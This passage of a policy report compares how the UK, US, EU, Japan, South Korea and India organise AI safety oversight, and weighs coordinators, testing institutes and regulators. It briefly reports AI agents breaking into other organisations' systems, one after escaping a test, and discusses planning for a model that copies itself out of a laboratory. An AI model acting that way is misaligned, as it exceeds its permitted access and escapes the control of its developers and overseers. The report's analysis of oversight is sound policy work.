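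On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so companies could again share models with the British institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays the story but gives no reason for the change. Neither the companies nor the White House had commented. British diplomacy may have helped, or the Americans may have finished their own review. In either case, the institute lost and regained its access because of decisions in Washington. A larger British budget might make the institute's tests more useful to developers, but it would not secure its access. Britain would need an agreement with the US government to do that, or legal power over models that companies want to sell in Britain.

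### Too many differences for two cases

The British institute has more money and staff than its American counterpart, a more visible testing record, a prime minister who quotes it and a history of steadier political support. Any of these could have caused the others, so the comparison doesn't show that Britain got better results because it spent more. Alarm about AI may also have contributed. The government announced the extra £120 million two days after organisations around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a common programming language. Any later improvements could therefore be partly due to the government's existing concern, not just the money.

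The US government can also test dangerous models outside its civilian institute, so that institute's small budget does not mean that the US does little testing overall. The National Security Agency, for example, reportedly examined Mythos. The British institute deals mostly with foreign companies, so it has more need to be useful to them than the American institute does.

Changes within each country are a little more informative than the differences between the two. The American institute received $10 million in each of three fiscal years, yet it published assessments in 2025 and had to stop in 2026. A budget cut cannot explain this, because its core funding did not change, but a decision by its superiors can. The British body was already doing good testing when it gained its higher rank. This is only one case, but it fits the earlier evidence from American rule-making that capable staff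 matter in their own right. The British reorganisation is four months old and the Super Intelligence Force is less than two months old, so it is too early to judge either.

The break-up of DSIT may provide better evidence. Burnham moved its AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office and its Government Digital Service to a culture ministry with much less political influence. The two units do different work, and he did not choose their destinations at random, but both left the same ministry in the same week. A researcher could track how often other departments act on each unit's advice over the next few years. It would also be a useful test if Congress doubled the American institute's budget to $20 million and left it inside NIST, because its funding would change while its formal position stayed the same.

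## How do the EU, Japan, South Korea and India organise it?

The British institute could lose access to a model because no law obliged the developer to provide it. The European Union has been able to enforce such a law since 2 August 2026, through a mid-ranking office in the European Commission. In Japan and South Korea, by contrast, the countries' leaders chair AI councils, which are supported by small technical staffs and have only mild powers over companies. India's government has proposed an interministerial group and decided against a new AI law for now.

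### The European Union: legal powers in a mid-ranking office

The Commission created its AI Office by a decision on 24 January 2024, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, followed that August. EP Think Tank (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission. The Commission could therefore reorganise or rename the office on its own, but only EU legislators can remove the duties that come with it. Because the office is part of the Commission, the Meroni limits on separate agencies also do not apply to it.

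The EU's AI Office has a modest rank. It is part of the Commission's technology department, and its head reports through the department's director-general to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. If departments cannot agree on a proposal, the commissioners decide, by majority vote if necessary. The AI Office has to persuade its superiors to ask for such a decision.

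Its legal powers are much stronger. It alone enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models on which chatbots and AI agents run. Since August it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

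National authorities enforce most of the act's other rules. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus, in force since July 2026, moved some of this work to the AI Office, which now supervises AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include law enforcement, border management and some financial institutions. The AI Office may therefore supervise a model while a national authority supervises a bank's use of it.

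The AI Board is meant to keep the national authorities consistent. Each member state sends a representative. The AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat, so its officials prepare the Board's papers. The Board can advise a national authority but cannot overrule it. If one country bans an AI system and another objects, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified. A member state that neglects its duties can also face a case in the EU's court, which is the kind of pressure Börzel described.

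The third body is a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. It can formally alert the AI Office that a model poses a risk across the EU, but the Commission decides how to respond.

Before the office could fine anyone, it organised a code of practice that tells developers how to comply with the act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. The prospect of enforcement may have encouraged the others to sign, although many already did much of what is in the code.

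### Fewer people than planned

Euronews (2024) reported that in early 2024 the Commission expected to need about 100 people, 20 of them from its own departments, and had planned for no extra money in the EU's 2021–27 budget plan. That December, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) that there were about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act. He wanted more than 200.

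The Commission then adopted a target of about that size. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer for question E-001868/25*, told Parliament that the aim was 202 full-time equivalents by the end of 2025. In July 2026, seven months after that deadline, a Commission official gave Soares a figure of 145, which is 57 short. The two figures may not count the same thing, however. Euronews (2025) had reported a plan for 140 full-time posts by the same date, and by that measure the office is roughly on target.

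Only about half of the 145 staff work mainly on the rules, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the safety team. The other four teams deal with subjects such as robotics, health and the spread of AI in industry. Counts of the safety team vary slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36, while *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported that Virkkunen had earlier told Parliament it had more than 40.

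The office may get 38 more staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described this expansion as already under way, but Soares reports that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the amendments, estimated that the Commission's new tasks would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom would have to be moved from existing jobs. Even if the EU pays for all 38 new posts, the office will have 15 fewer people for the work it was already doing.

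The EU AI Office faces other obstacles besides money. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it has had trouble recruiting, though its safety team has attracted some top researchers. That team had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico's reporting. The head of the AI Office ran it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to lead the team. He is an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety.

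### The first requests for information

The office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models already in use. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with it.

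OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that had to answer questions about safety. Over the summer an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into three other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office sent its requests after judging the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. An institute without legal powers would have had to rely on those documents or ask the companies to volunteer more.

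Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a test. If that exemption applies, hiring more people will not bring such incidents under the act.

Several observers say a shortage of staff has limited enforcement or soon will. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The New York Times, after more than 20 interviews, concluded that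 staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement. Voss remains unhappy too, but he has recently blamed the Commission's working methods for failing to keep pace with AI.

The Commission comes close to agreeing with Touzet and Pour Demain, who want a stronger office and so can be expected to complain. Its own proposal described the AI Office's staff as "fully allocated". Their warnings are probably most accurate about the next stage. A few lawyers can write to 30 companies, but the office will need far more people, with technical skills, to read the replies, test a model that a developer says is safe and defend a fine in court.

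Factors other than staffing could also explain the act's slow implementation. The New York Times reports that fears about competitiveness slowed it, and President Trump has threatened the EU over its fines on American firms. A Commission worried about retaliation might move slowly even with 300 people.

The EU also has a coordination problem inside the Commission. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, while the AI Act covers the underlying models. The teams that enforce the two laws belong to the same department, but Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, thinks the main remaining gap is institutional and wants the teams to connect their risk assessments. Peters observed that merged ministries often have the same problem.

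### Japan: the whole cabinet and a small institute

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, established an AI Strategic Headquarters, which began work that September. The prime minister leads it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and all the other ministers are members. A coordinating body could hardly rank higher, but this one is in effect the cabinet, and every member has another job.

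Officials in the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, prepare the headquarters' work with advice from a panel of outside experts. They can draft a plan, circulate it to the ministries and bring the headquarters a text that most ministers already accept. The act also lets the headquarters ask ministries and public agencies for documents and other help. If two ministers still disagree, the prime minister can settle the matter because he or she appoints them both. But Japanese cabinets decide unanimously by convention, so a minister who objects can still delay a decision.

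The headquarters has produced guidelines for people who develop and use AI, and a national AI plan that the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Its influence over companies is much weaker. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that the act provides for guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, but no penalties for private firms. In January 2026, when users were making sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok, the Cabinet Office asked the company behind it for improvements. The act gave officials little to threaten the company with except bad publicity, although other laws might have applied.

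The Japan AI Safety Institute does the technical work. It opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and its secretariat had about 23 people in six teams that year. It has published guides on evaluating AI systems and on testing them by attacking them. The government has since said it wants to enlarge the institute considerably.

### South Korea: a deputy prime minister with small fines

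South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, gives a legal basis to a national AI committee that the president chairs. President Lee Jae-myung had relaunched the committee in September 2025 as the National AI Strategy Committee, with ministers and outside experts as members. A support unit, which includes officials on loan from ministries, prepares the committee's work between meetings. Ministries also appoint chief AI officers, who meet in a separate council.

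In October 2025 the government also made the science minister a deputy prime minister. He chairs a meeting of ministers on science and technology, including AI. A dispute between the industry ministry and the data protection regulator, for example, could go to him first, and to the president only if he failed to resolve it. That should save the president some time if the other ministers expect the president to back him.

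The deputy prime minister has some influence over other ministries, because his ministry reviews their main research programmes and proposes how to divide the money among them. None of the other three systems has anything this close to authority over other bodies' budgets, though the power covers only research money.

Korea has tried this kind of promotion before. It made its science minister a deputy prime minister in 2004, and the next president's government abolished the arrangement in 2008. Legislation set the rank both times, which shows that putting a rank in law offers little protection when a new president has enough votes in parliament.

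South Korea's science ministry can investigate developers and order them to correct violations, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is tens of thousands of times higher. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute. The government planned for at least 30 staff and a tentative annual budget of 10 billion to 20 billion won (roughly $7 million to $14 million), in the same range as the American institute's. The strategy committee's best-known product so far is a national action plan, published in draft in December 2025. Like Japan's plan, it covers building an AI industry at least as much as safety.

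### India: a proposed group and existing laws

India's AI governance guidelines, published by the electronics and IT ministry in November 2025, propose an AI Governance Group of ministries, regulators and advisory bodies to guide policy across government. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group, and the country's AI safety institute would do the technical work. Regulators for banking, telecoms and other industries would keep their powers, and the government would rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. Prabhakar and colleagues still called India's AI governance structure "evolving" in their survey of policy up to 15 August 2026.

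The design makes little provision for the work between meetings. An expert committee can write good advice, but outside experts with other jobs cannot spend a week chasing four ministries for comments. Officials in the IT ministry would probably end up doing that, which would make their ministry a lead agency, with the advantages of that role and the suspicion it attracts. The group also would not have the final word in a dispute. Under India's rules of government business, ministers who cannot agree take the matter to the cabinet, usually after the country's most senior civil servant has tried to broker a compromise.

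India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It is a network in which a small hub coordinates projects at universities and other partners. This work had an initial allotment of 200 million rupees, or about $2.3 million. That is about 0.2% of the sum approved for the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme that also pays for computing power and start-ups. With a network, the government does not have to compete with private firms for full-time testers, and it can draw on people in many cities who speak many languages. A network is less suited to emergencies, because a professor with classes to teach may not be free when a ministry needs an answer in two days.

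India has acted without the group. In February 2026 the IT ministry used its existing powers over online platforms to require labels on AI-generated content. This doesn't show whether India needs a coordinating body, because the labels fell within one ministry's responsibilities. Withdrawing an AI product from hospitals would be a harder test.

### Rank and legal powers side by side

The table gives the latest dated figures for each arrangement. "Not found" means no reliable figure was available, though a budget may still include the amount.

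| | European Union | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Office inside a Commission department | Prime minister leads all ministers (September 2025) | President chairs; science minister is a deputy prime minister (October 2025) | Interministerial group, as proposed in November 2025 |
| Dedicated staff | 145, including 38 on safety (July 2026) | About 23 at the institute (2024); headquarters staff not found | At least 30 planned for the institute (2024); support unit not found | Not found |
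| Own budget | Separate total not found | Not found | 10–20 billion won a year planned for the institute (2024) | 200 million rupees initially available for the institute (2025) |
| Budget authority over others | None over member states | None in the AI Promotion Act | Science ministry reviews other ministries' research budgets | None found in the proposal |
| Statutory footing | Commission decision (2024); duties in the AI Act | AI Promotion Act (2025) for the headquarters | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | None; the design rests on guidelines |
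| Power over AI companies | Information, model access, orders, large fines (August 2026) | Guidance, requests and publicity | Investigations, orders and small fines, with a grace period | Existing laws only |
| Who prepares decisions | AI Office | Cabinet Office | Committee's support unit | Probably the IT ministry |
| Who settles disputes | Commissioners; the EU's court on legal duties | Prime minister | Deputy prime minister, then the president | Cabinet |
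| Main output | Code of practice (July 2025), first requests (August 2026) | Guidelines and national plan (December 2025) | Draft action plan (December 2025) | Nothing found from the group |

The technical teams are similar in size. The EU's safety team has about 38 people, Japan's institute had about 23 and Korea planned for at least 30, though the two Asian figures are old and both institutes may have grown. The EU's team has more power over developers. If a developer sends vague documents, EU officials can set a deadline and threaten a fine, while Japanese officials can only ask again and complain in public.

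High rank helps a coordinating body get other parts of government to act. Suppose an AI agent copies patient records from a public hospital. In Tokyo or Seoul, the head of government could get the health, security and industry ministers to agree the same afternoon on whether hospitals should stop using the product. But they would be guessing if the developer withheld its logs and the institute had nobody free to test the model. In Brussels, the AI Office could demand the logs but could not order a Spanish hospital to stop using the product. The Spanish authorities would have to decide that, and the AI Board could only advise them.

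Korea could do some of both, since its science minister has investigators as well as rank. But a foreign developer might well choose to pay a $20,000 fine rather than hand over its logs. The Korean ministry and the EU's AI Office are also both charged with promoting the AI industry. This leaves them open to the complaint once made about the Atomic Energy Commission, that it promoted the industry it regulated, although the EU at least puts promotion and enforcement in separate teams.

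None of this shows which arrangement makes AI safer. Prabhakar and colleagues, whose comparison includes all four, deliberately judge only what policies provide on paper. Counting outputs would not help much either, because a committee of ministers can adopt a plan once its members agree, while an enforcement office has to deal with companies that may resist. Measuring how long each government takes to get a reliable account of a serious incident would be more informative. OpenAI disclosed its agent's break-in in July 2026, and the EU's AI Office sent its first requests in late August, about three or four weeks after its powers began. There is no comparable date for Japan, South Korea or India.

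## Should a country create a statutory AI safety authority?

The EU's AI Office could demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic because a law gave it the power to do so. Parliamentary committees in Britain and senators in the United States want their own governments to have similar powers, but they disagree about who should hold them. Most proposals fit one of three models: a stronger coordinator at the centre of government, a statutory testing institute, or a regulator that can license or block AI models. A country could eventually have all three, but few governments have enough money and skilled people to build them at once.

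### A coordinator who answers to the prime minister

The British government has preferred this model so far. Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the AI Taskforce reports directly to the prime minister and that Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it. On 30 November Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

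A government can appoint a coordinator in days because it needs no new law. The coordinator gets rank and some staff, and works best on problems inside government. If Burnham chairs the committee, a minister who dislikes its decision has nobody higher to appeal to. McCaffrey's rank helped him under the same condition. But Burnham can only ask developers to be open about their models.

The arrangement also depends on one person's attention. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times describing AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office in July. By the end of November he had promised to take personal charge of it. His interest could fade as quickly as it grew, as happened with the American hydrogen programme.

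Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would establish the coordinator by statute. His AI Regulation Bill of 2023 would create an AI Authority to align the existing regulators' approaches and look for gaps between them. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, still argues for a law that covers every sector. His authority would outlast a change of prime minister, but it would sit outside the cabinet, so it might struggle to settle disputes between ministers.

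### Testers with a legal right to test

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, with members from both Houses and several parties, reported on AI in September 2026. It wants to give the AI Security Institute a statutory basis and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

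In the US, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already have supercomputers and staff with security clearances. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them, or risk fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

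A testing institute of this kind would have dedicated staff, its own budget and a statute, but little rank. Research on American rule-making supports creating one, because capable staff mattered there even when the president had firm control. Britain's temporary loss of access to American models in September shows why a legal right to test would be useful. However, the American institute's findings apparently had little influence on the decision about Anthropic's models, and a right to test would not have changed that. The pandemic office also shows that a statute does not keep an office staffed.

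The right would also be more useful to the US than to Britain. A British law could set conditions for models that companies offer in Britain, but Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 there. Burnham's main fear is AI that improves itself without human direction. That concerns work inside developers' laboratories, many of them in California, which American law can regulate directly.

### A regulator that can say no

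The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a single, independent regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* describes a body that would take complaints about AI, set codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. High-risk systems would need its approval in advance. The regulator could also block a launch, order a product off the market and settle individual cases cheaply.

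A Commons committee covering business and science has proposed a narrower regulator (summarised in the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). The regulator would focus on high-risk systems and could pause dangerous training or prohibit deployment. The AI Security Institute would remain separate and supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks society should accept.

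The narrower design looks easier to run. The Joint Committee's regulator would handle discrimination in hiring, privacy and the most advanced models, so many complaints about benefit decisions could take staff away from work on a dangerous model. But handling complaints could also help a new regulator build the support it would need, as Linos and Pegram found it did for human rights institutions.

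Many supporters of licensing have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. Daniel Carpenter, who has written extensively about the agency, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). By approval regulation they mean that a product needs a government licence, which depends at least partly on experiments that meet a minimum standard. They identify several ways in which advanced AI fits this poorly:

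- The product is hard to define. An approved drug stays the same molecule, while a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.
- Regulators face deep uncertainty about the harms, so they may not know what to test for.
- The harm can spread to people who never used the product.
- Several companies may share the work of building and running one system, and it is not obvious which of them should apply for the licence.

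The break-ins of 2026 show that licensing can come too late to prevent harm. A drug in storage harms nobody, but OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI would have applied for a licence. The Commons committee's power to pause training and testing addresses this, but only if the regulator knows about the test.

Licensing also requires tests that can show a model is safe. The British institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet give confident assurance of this (cited in Relins and Birks, 2026, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*). Its directors wrote something similar about safety techniques in November. A licence might therefore reassure the public more than the evidence justifies. A regulator could still refuse models that fail a test, since finding a serious flaw is easier than proving that none exists.

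Carpenter and Ezell think governments could overcome some of these difficulties by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving their tests. The FDA's powers grew in stages. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, after an untested medicine had killed more than 100 people, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962. That history supports gradual change, but it is also a warning that each step usually follows serious harm.

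Under the version of California's SB 813 that state senator Jerry McNerney put forward in 2025, the attorney general would approve private expert organisations to assess and certify AI models, and developers whose models passed would gain a defence against some lawsuits. Private certifiers could pay salaries that a government cannot. But if developers could choose their certifier, a strict one might lose business. SB 53, which California did enact that September, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not license anyone.

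The table shows what each model would have in its usual form.

| | Central coordinator | Statutory testing institute | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | High | Low or middling | Middling |
| Dedicated staff | Few, mostly generalists | Technical evaluators | Lawyers, inspectors and evaluators |
| Own budget | Small | Medium | Large, perhaps partly from fees |
| Budget authority over others | Possible, but no current proposal centres on it | None | None |
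| Statutory footing | Usually none | Yes | Yes |
| Power over AI companies | Persuasion | Access to models | Orders, fines and bans |

In the US, the president could probably dismiss the regulator's leaders at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### Companies that ask for regulation

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, OpenAI wants the biggest AI companies to face independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for legislation in November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

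Both companies have an interest in the outcome, even if they are sincere. As TechRadar points out, a rich company can absorb the cost of independent testing much more easily than a poor one. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would spare small firms at first, but a growing rival would face the full cost just as it began to compete. The two companies' support makes legislation easier to pass, but it is not evidence that a particular design would work.

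### Bans, kill switches and the government's answer

Some legislators want a ban on superintelligence. The chair of the Joint Committee, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill that defines it as AI able to damage national security by neutralising or getting round human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, plus a moratorium on AI development until the country has safety rules. A ban would still need skilled evaluators to judge whether a model meets the definition of superintelligence.

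Sobel also proposed a "kill switch", an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency and let operators challenge the order in the High Court, as Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* explains. This power would need no new regulator, but the minister would need good advice within hours. A bipartisan American bill of July 2026 would instead require companies to keep the ability to shut down their own systems, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

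The British government has resisted most of this. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the superintelligence ban, but the government called it the wrong approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that ministers also rejected the kill switch, and that the ban was unlikely to get far beyond its second reading, due on 13 November. The deadline for replying to the Joint Committee has passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

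Ministers may add a smaller measure to the cyber bill. In October Narayan said they were considering how organisations should identify and report near misses that involve AI. Such reports would give a coordinator or a testing institute better information, but neither would gain the power to stop anything.

### Can a statute keep up with AI?

EU legislators adopted the AI Act in 2024 and were already amending it in 2026. Critics of AI legislation can fairly cite this, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that rulemaking often moves more slowly than the technology. But a statute does not have to contain every technical detail. Parliament could fix the duties that will probably stay useful, such as giving testers access and reporting incidents, and let the authority revise the list of tests every year. An expiry date like the one in the American Senate bill would force legislators to review the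 whole scheme. This flexibility would make it harder for companies to predict what the authority will ask of them.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests a way to prepare for emergencies that are hard to predict. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory. Developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.

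The authority would then compare the plans. It could discover before an emergency, for example, that a developer and its cloud provider are each relying on the other to cut off an escaped model. Companies might promise more than they intend to do, so Mengesha proposes measures such as bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. Nobody has tried the registry for AI, but a coordinator or a regulator could run it, and it would cost far less than licensing.

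### One regulator or thirteen?

At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that involve AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In a June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Harper, a member of the last Conservative government, opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and weigh them against their duties on growth and innovation. The data protection regulator told the Joint Committee that current law could cope with AI's challenges to privacy.

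The case for relying on existing regulators is strong where the harm from an AI system depends on where it is used. A medical regulator knows how dangerous a missed diagnosis is, and a new AI authority would take years to learn as much about hospitals, banks and railways as their regulators already know.

Relins and Birks explain why this knowledge may not be enough. Police forces used to buy AI tools that did one job, such as matching faces. Researchers could measure how often a tool was wrong and whether it made more mistakes with some ethnic groups, and forces could learn from each other's results. A general-purpose model can both summarise a witness statement and assess a risk to a child, often with no agreed right answer to check it against. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of such models until a national body with real authority has produced adequate evidence.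 Their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and its argument is partly conceptual, but it identifies work that 13 regulators would do badly if each did it alone.

One institute should probably test the models, while existing regulators decide how hospitals or police forces may use them. The regulators told the Joint Committee that they needed more money and closer cooperation, so this arrangement would require extra funding.

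A single regulator would also be an obvious target for companies. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called the risk of regulatory capture in AI "real and growing" (Society for Computers and Law, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). The Commons committee's plan offers some protection, because a company would have to influence the ministers who set the limits, the institute that supplies the evidence and the regulator that enforces the rules. Mengesha proposes that a technical panel with rotating members choose the scenarios. Neither measure helps much if all the experts come from the same few companies and hope to return to them.

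### What £10 million a year would buy

In October the British Treasury promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Suppose that a smaller country has the same amount for AI safety, and can spend it on a minister's office, on evaluators or on posts in existing regulators. The figures here are assumptions chosen to be realistic for Britain:

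- An official in the minister's office earns £60,000, a specialist in a regulator £70,000 and an evaluator £120,000.
- Pensions and employment taxes add 45% to each salary, and office costs add £15,000 a person.
- Each evaluator also needs £110,000 a year for computing power.
- Testing one model takes ten evaluators six weeks, which is 60 person-weeks. Each evaluator spends 22 weeks a year on such tests and the rest on research, training and leave.
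- The minister's own salary and the cost of setting up offices come from other budgets.

An official then costs £102,000 a year, a specialist £116,500 and an evaluator £299,000.

| Choice | People | Models tested a year | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's office only | 98 officials | None | Nobody can check what developers claim |
| Evaluators only | 33 evaluators | 12 | Nobody takes the results to ministers |
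| Existing regulators only | 85 specialists, six or seven in each of 13 regulators | None | No shared testing team or computing power |
| A mixture | 12 officials, 20 evaluators and 24 specialists | 7 | Specialists for only a few regulators |

Spending everything on the minister's office is the worst choice. New Zealand's prime minister has 12 advisers to cover all cabinet papers, so a 98th official would add very little. The mixture produces seven tests a year, compared with 12 from hiring only evaluators, but it also pays for people who can use the results. If ministers acted on a quarter of the 12 tests, three decisions would change. If a small office and some informed regulators raised the share to half, seven tests would change three or four. These shares are guesses, but to match hiring only evaluators, the mixture only has to make each test about 1.7 times as likely to change a decision.

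The exercise can also be used to estimate the cost of narrowing the gap with industry salaries, which governments are said to be unable to match. If the government doubled evaluators' pay to £240,000, each would cost £473,000, with computing and office costs unchanged, and the budget would pay for 21 evaluators instead of 33. This would be worthwhile if the better-paid evaluators each got about 60% more done, which seems possible because one person may spot a flaw that a whole team has missed. The higher salary still would not match the best private offers, but evidently pay is not all that attracts technical specialists, since the British institute has recruited more than 100 of them, according to Narayan.

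The assumptions may be too generous. If the British institute spends about £60 million a year, it spends as much as £600,000 per specialist, although that money also pays for grants and other staff. At that rate, £10 million would pay for 16 evaluators and about six tests a year.

A full licensing authority would cost more than this budget allows. Pour Demain recommended a minimum of 160 people for the EU. At the cost of a regulator's specialist, that many staff would require £18.6 million a year, excluding computing power. Fees from developers could cover the difference, as they cover a large part of the FDA's costs, but the authority would then depend on income from the companies it supervised.

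A country with this much money would do best to first hire the evaluators and a dozen officials near the head of government. Its first AI safety statute could be short, with a right to test models, a duty to report serious incidents and a power to suspend a product temporarily. Each would be useful even while the tests are imperfect. A general licence would be harder to justify until the testers can say with some confidence what a pass means.

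## What would an international AI safety body need?

A British right to test AI models would not cover a model that its developer keeps out of Britain. National laws leave gaps like this one, so governments have started or proposed international bodies, from a yearly dialogue at the United Nations to an inspectorate like the one for nuclear material. These bodies work under harder conditions than a coordinator inside one government, because no prime minister can settle disputes between members, and a member that dislikes a decision can ignore it or leave.

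Most of these bodies have a secretariat, a permanent staff that serves them between meetings of their member states. Existing secretariats range from four people to several thousand. Two researchers have compared dozens of organisations to find out what helps them work well, though neither studied AI.

### Alive, dead or a zombie

An international organisation can keep its offices and hold meetings for decades without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) used data from 1948 to 2013 to study 70 organisations that aimed at free trade among their members. She counted an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive. For the others, she used an economic model to predict how much the members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language.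 She classed an organisation as alive if its members met at least once a year and traded at least as much as predicted, and as a "zombie" if they met but traded less.

About 52% of the organizations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, which North African states founded in 1988, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency. Its members did not meet in full again until 2012. Most research datasets recorded the union as existing throughout.

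Gray expected the quality of staff to be decisive. She could not measure it directly, so she used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in the secretariat's city. This was nothing in Brussels, 25% in Jakarta and 50% in Freetown. She reasoned that talented officials who can choose between organisations will avoid a difficult city. At the Caribbean Community's secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, consultants found that young staff tended to stay just long enough to improve their CVs.

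She also rated how much a secretariat could do in practice on a scale from 0 to 5. A secretariat that only gathered information and gave advice scored 2, one that could amend proposals scored 3, and one that could veto them scored 4. Organisations in more attractive cities and those with more autonomy were more likely to be alive, even after she allowed for the members' wealth, their armed conflicts and how similarly they voted at the UN. The result for autonomy was clearer when she compared living organisations with dead ones than with zombies.

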